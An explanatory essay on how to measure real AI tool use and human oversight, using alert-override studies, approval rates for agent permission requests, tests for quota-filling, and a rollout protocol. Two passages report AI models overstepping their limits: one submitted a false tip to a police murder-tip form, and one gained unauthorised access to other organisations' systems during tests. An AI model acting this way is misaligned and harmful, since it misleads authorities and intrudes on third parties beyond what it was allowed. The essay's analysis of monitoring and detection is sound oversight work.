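In the last row, the number of harmful events has risen by half, from 40 to 60, while the measured rate is slightly lower than before the quota. The numbers are invented, and it is unknown how often mandates push people into unsuitable tasks. But if a monitor published the number of harmful events alongside the rate, readers could at least notice the increase.

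### What a click on "accept" shows

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an AI system proposes. The log records each approval, but not whether the person checked anything. Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades, because doctors can usually dismiss their prescribing software's warnings with a click.

Doctors dismiss most of the alerts they see when entering orders by computer. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, examined 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Where experts reviewed the patients' records, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

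A hospital's override rate is almost useless for predicting which end of that range it falls at. In one of the intensive-care studies in the review, doctors overrode about 87% of warnings about drug combinations, and the reviewers considered none of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 91.9%, and the reviewers considered 82% of the overrides appropriate. Each research team set its own criteria, which may account for some of the difference, but a manager looking only at the two logs would have thought the hospitals were similar.

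Some high override rates reflect poor decisions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them, and reviewers who assessed a sample of 289 overrides judged only 29.4% appropriate. If that sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 55% of all the warnings. Doctors who had triggered more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5%, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. They may have paid less attention because they saw so many warnings, or they may have treated more patients for whom the warnings were irrelevant.

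In other cases the alerts are the problem. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the figure for all alerts would presumably be higher. Still, a doctor who dismissed nearly every alert in that sample would usually have been right.

Asking doctors why they overrode an alert gives only limited evidence of what they did next. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. For a third of those overrides, they selected a reason saying they would monitor the patient, and for 13% they selected no reason. An investigator would have to look for the blood tests to find out whether the doctors did the monitoring.

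Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, such as to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

The 97% approval rate doesn't establish that people approve commands without looking, because most commands are safe. If ten of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a careful programmer might reject exactly those ten, while a careless one rejects ten at random. Both approve 99% of the commands, but the careless programmer approves, on average, 9.9 of the dangerous ones.

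Telling whether people approve requests carefully or out of habit requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and during each session the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

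This is evidence that an approval click can mean very little, but real users may do better than 13.6%, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a company that rewards heavy use of agents will tend to give each employee more requests to judge, and the results from both the testers and the kidney-alert study are reasons to worry about that.

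Interrupting an AI is a better sign of attention than accepting its output unchanged. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each step more often than others did, but also interrupted it more often. Someone who stops an agent halfway through a job has probably been watching it, but a doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft unchanged may have found nothing to correct or may not have read it.

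Approval counts will also become harder to compare over time. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the automatic check by default, so the log will contain fewer human approvals even if people are as careful as before.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes a log contains clear evidence of a problem and nobody looks at it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the form and submitted it.

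The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic took more than two months to discover what its model had done, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

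The police site had a record of the model's tip throughout, and Anthropic evidently had one too. The model's job was to complete tasks on webpages, so a submitted form probably looked like a routine success. To find the tip, someone had to search for forms the model should not have sent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists such submissions as one of four kinds of unintended action the company has identified, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

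The delay reflects poorly on Anthropic's monitoring, but the incident also shows why logs are worth keeping. Anthropic could use its records to work out which model had sent the tip, when, and during what task. A survey couldn't have uncovered this, since the police didn't know there was anything to report.

Anthropic has reconstructed more serious incidents in the same way. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told that it wasn't. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

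It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four serious cases and no others. That is reassuring, but Claude would not have reviewed any serious cases that the first pass missed.

The fourth case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it more than six months later. The EU's logging duties wouldn't necessarily cover transcripts of this kind, but a company that deleted its transcripts as soon as the Act's six-month minimum had passed could have had nothing left to search.

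## Tests that separate work use from quota-filling

An employer or outside evaluator who suspects that a usage log is full of filler can test for it in several ways. Each test can miss filler or mistake honest use for it. The examples below assume a target of 200 queries a month.

| Test | Data needed | Filler that passes | Honest use that looks like filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching at the target | Each person's monthly count | An agent that stops at 230 | A scheduled job that sends ten queries on each of 20 workdays |
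| Rush before the deadline | The date of each query | An agent that sends a few queries a day | Closing the accounts at month's end |
| Repeated or irrelevant text | The text of each query and the person's job | Varied questions about the person's job | Asking again after a poor answer |
| Drop when the target is lowered or removed | Counts before and after, and a comparison group | Padding by people who think managers still watch the count | Learning to get an answer with one query instead of five |
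| Output in finished work | The assistant's answers and the finished documents | Pasting in text that nobody needed | Advice that leaves no text behind |
| Interviews or observation | A small random sample of users | A plausible story | Forgetting what an answer was for |

### Measuring bunching

The usual measure of bunching is the excess mass,

b = (B − C) ÷ C,

where B is the number of people whose counts are near the target and C is the number who would have been there without it.

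Suppose 130 people at a company of 1,000 log between 200 and 209 queries. The evaluator fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the target and estimates that only 20 people would have been in that range without the target. Then b = (130 − 20) ÷ 20 = 5.5, and the target accounts for 110 extra people in the range, or 11% of the staff.

The value of b depends on how wide a range the evaluator chooses. If the range is widened to 200–229 and the added part holds the 40 people the curve predicts, b falls to (170 − 60) ÷ 60 = 1.8, although there are still 110 extra people, so that number is worth reporting too. Neither figure measures the amount of filler, which also depends on how many queries those people would otherwise have sent. If they would have sent 150 each, they added 5,500 queries, but if they would have sent 20 each, they added 19,800.

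Economists developed this method to study taxes, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews its spread to areas such as education and welfare programmes. Its weakness is that nobody can observe C. A usage target may attract people who would otherwise have sent 20 queries or none, so it can distort the counts that the evaluator uses to draw the curve. The same employees' counts from before the target, or the counts of colleagues with a different target, give a better estimate of C.

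Usage logs also follow the same people month after month. In *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, Marx (2018) found that this can bias the standard methods for estimating bunching. Those methods overestimated bunching among charities and, in simulations based on household incomes, detected it too often. Someone who stopped at 200 in May will probably do so again in June, so ten months of records for 1,000 people contain much less information than records for 10,000 different people.

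### Checking dates and text

An evaluator can separate a quota rush from real month-end work by moving the quota deadline to the 15th for a random half of teams. If those teams' rush moves to the middle of the month, the deadline caused it. Accountants would still be busiest at the end of the month because their work is due then. The test fails if people have an agent spread their quota-filling use evenly over the month.

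Content checks are also easy to defeat. An employee can ask the assistant for 140 different questions that a salesperson might ask, then submit them one at a time, and the questions would pass tests for both repetition and relevance. Software that looks for near-identical wording would catch cruder padding, but it would also flag someone repeatedly revising a prompt to improve it.

The kinds of requests people make may help separate work use from quota-filling. Gong and colleagues found that when the Chinese medical-device company lowered its target, requests for information or advice fell by 31.0 per employee per month, while requests to produce or change something rose by 3.4. Quick questions are probably the easiest way to meet a quota. But a question can be valuable, and the Microsoft engineer's requests for unwanted prototypes would have counted as requests to produce something.

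### Following use and output

A drop in queries after a company drops its usage target is hard to interpret alone, because people who get better at using AI may need fewer queries. Young points out that agents worsen this problem. Once an agent runs a task on a schedule, people stop starting it themselves, so a company that has handed over the work sees the same drop in queries as one that has given up on the tool. The evaluator needs to check whether the work still gets done and how long it takes.

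Tracing AI output into finished work helps separate work use from quota-filling, but few systems outside programming record enough to do it. Young suggests recording whether each piece of an agent's work was accepted after human review, overridden, abandoned, passed to a person by design, or let through unreviewed. Young has not built this, partly because many systems don't link a person's later decision to the agent's output. Even with such records, a high share of unreviewed work could mean either that the agent is reliable or that nobody is checking.

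Sometimes the simplest test is to ask users whether they needed the answer to a query. If an interviewer asks 200 randomly chosen users about one recent query each, and 60 admit they didn't need the answer, the estimated filler share is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. This is precise enough to distinguish a serious problem from a minor one. People are more likely to be honest with an interviewer from outside the company who won't pass on names, but some still won't admit to unnecessary queries, so the estimate is probably too low.

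One audit in one office may not be enough, because gaming of the same target can vary between places and over time. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* used several methods to investigate why gaming of a waiting-time target varied in this way across four health organisations over six years.

Evaluators can also check whether the software counts usage correctly. The Canadian mental health hospital ran scripted sessions, reported in *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases*, that helped it discover that its software counted a patient as seen only after the user had completed a certain action. A company could similarly send 50 known queries through a test account and compare them with what its AI dashboard reports. This test takes little effort, but it can't show why employees send their queries.

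### Young's adoption telemetry

Young's proposal, published in August 2026, uses logs to sort people into five stages of adoption. It calls this "adoption telemetry".

| Stage | What the log must show |
|---|---|
| Notice | An account, but no real activity |
| Attempt | At least one use |
| Navigate | Activity in at least three different weeks |
| Transform | Activity in at least six weeks, 60% of sessions with 12 or more turns, and a 55% success rate on tasks |
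| Embed | Everything required for Transform, plus activity in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

The software reports results only for groups of at least 50 people and periods of at least 60 days. It identifies the stage where a group gets stuck and suggests a type of remedy. For example, if many people have never opened the AI tool, the software recommends making sure they know about it and have access before offering training.

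Young tested the scheme on six simulated groups, one healthy and five with a particular problem, such as a few enthusiasts accounting for most of the activity. Each had 167 users and 149 days of data. The software made the intended diagnosis every time. At least 98% of people reached Navigate or beyond in both the healthy group and a group whose use was regular but shallow. But 25.1% of the healthy group reached the last two stages, compared with nobody in the shallow group, a difference that an ordinary active-user rate would not show.

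Young says that the thresholds are unvalidated and were developed together with the simulated groups, so the test shows only that the software can find the patterns it was built to find. None of the six groups was filling a quota, so the test doesn't show whether the scheme can detect filler. Young argues that sustained, successful use is harder to fake than a count, but accepts that people could still fake it and that the scores would become less reliable if used as targets. A 12-turn conversation about nothing would help an employee reach the Transform stage if the system recorded every answer as a success. The usual data exports from office assistants don't record task success, so companies couldn't calculate the last two stages from those exports alone.

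Young is affiliated with PolyWise Partners, a consultancy that could gain if companies want this kind of diagnosis. Publishing the thresholds and the code is a good safeguard, because anyone with real data can test them.

### What the standard EHR measures needed

EHR researchers have already found out how much work remains after someone publishes a set of definitions. Sinsky, Rule and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics for assessing physician activity using electronic health record log data*, proposed seven standard measures:

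- total time in the EHR
- time in the EHR outside scheduled patient hours
- time writing notes
- time on prescriptions
- time on the inbox
- the share of orders that colleagues helped with
- the share of a session in which the doctor is not using the EHR, called "undivided attention"

They described the last one as aspirational. The time measures are per eight hours of scheduled patient time, as Henry explains in *7 key ways to gauge physician time lost to EHR work*. A doctor who spends 15 hours in the EHR during a week with 24 scheduled hours scores five. AI dashboards could use a similar adjustment, so that someone on leave for half the month doesn't look like a reluctant user.

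Melnick, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing physician EHR use with vendor derived data*, tried to calculate all seven measures at two American health systems, one using Epic's software and the other Cerner's. They could calculate only five, because the data didn't separate prescriptions from other orders and the start and end times of visits were missing or inaccurate. The data also couldn't reliably separate clinic work from hospital work or show teaching doctors' scheduled hours, so the analysis covered only 573 of the 3,048 doctors they had considered. The two health systems differed strikingly in work outside scheduled hours, but Melnick and colleagues thought the vendors' different definitions probably explained this.

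Even one vendor's figures could mislead. *Refining Vendor-Defined Measures to Accurately Quantify EHR Workload* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2023) describes two doctors who each see patients for 24 hours a week and use the EHR in the same way. One sees patients on five days and the other on three. Epic's measure of work outside scheduled hours leaves out the half-hour before the first appointment and the half-hour after the last one each day, so it excludes five hours a week for the first doctor and three for the second. As a result, the second doctor seems to work two more hours outside scheduled time. Arndt and colleagues recommend counting those half-hours and checking measures of active use against direct observation.

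Young's thresholds have not yet been tested in any of these ways. They will probably be harder to validate than the EHR measures, because an observer can time a doctor with a stopwatch but has no equally simple way to tell whether AI has transformed someone's work.

### The privacy cost

Reading people's queries gives the best evidence of filler but is also the most intrusive test. A query can reveal that an employee is ill, plans to resign or doesn't know something they should. Employees who know that managers read their queries may ask those questions on a personal account, or write filler that looks more like work. The log would then be less complete and harder to interpret.

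Young argues that scoring individuals would damage the trust on which honest usage data depend. These tests also make too many mistakes about individuals, which is another reason to report only on groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees pad their counts, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 80 people who are padding and 90 who aren't. A manager who disciplined all 170 would be wrong about more than half of them. But an evaluator who knew the test's error rates could still estimate from the total that about 100 people were padding.

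The evaluator still needs individual records. A team that averages 200 queries might have everyone at 200, or half at zero and half at 400. The evaluator also has to follow the same people over time to find out whose use lasts after a target ends. Even Young's scheme classifies each user before it reports on the group. Individual data can also help a company offer training to people who are struggling.

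A sensible compromise is to let a few analysts work with coded records while managers see only group results. In the study by Melnick and colleagues, a third party matched the doctors to their personal details so that the researchers never learned the doctors' identities. The researchers also merged small specialties into larger categories. A code number gives less protection when only one person in a company has a particular job, and the text of a query can reveal who wrote it even if the record is coded.

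### A protocol for one firm

Suppose a company has 2,400 customer service staff in 40 equal teams and wants to know whether an AI assistant would help them. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose one outcome beforehand.** The company picks complaints resolved per paid hour, leaving out any that the customer reopens within 14 days. It writes down the analysis too, so that nobody can later choose whichever figure happened to improve.
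2. **Record a baseline.** It measures this outcome in every team for three months.
3. **Stagger the rollout at random.** It draws lots to divide the teams into four groups of ten. One group gets the assistant and training at the start of month 4, and the others follow in months 6, 8 and 10.
4. **Set no individual targets.** There is no leaderboard, managers don't see anyone's count, and the company promises in writing that use won't affect reviews.
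5. **Sample the content.** Each month, reviewers outside management read one query from each of 200 randomly chosen users, with names removed. An outside interviewer asks another 20 what they did with a recent answer. Staff know about both checks in advance, and the reviewers delete their copies afterwards.
6. **Compare teams in the same months.** The analysts compare teams that have the assistant with those still waiting for it.

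Suppose every group starts at 2.00 complaints an hour. In months 4 and 5, the ten teams with the assistant average 2.10 and the 30 waiting teams average 2.04. The estimated effect of offering the assistant is 0.06 complaints an hour, or 3%, regardless of how many queries anyone sent.

Results from those two months would be inconclusive. If a team's results typically vary by 4% for unrelated reasons, the 95% confidence interval would be about three percentage points either side of the estimate. Adding months 6 to 9 would narrow it. From month 10 every team has the assistant, leaving no comparison group. The estimate will be too low if waiting teams benefit from using chatbots on personal accounts, so the company should ask about this in an anonymous survey.

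The content sample can help explain a disappointing result. If most queries are real work but the outcome doesn't improve, the assistant may not help much with these complaints. If many queries are filler even without a target, staff may not believe the company's promise. If hardly anyone uses the assistant and the company thinks some pressure would help, it could set a modest, temporary target for a random half of the teams and compare the same outcome again.
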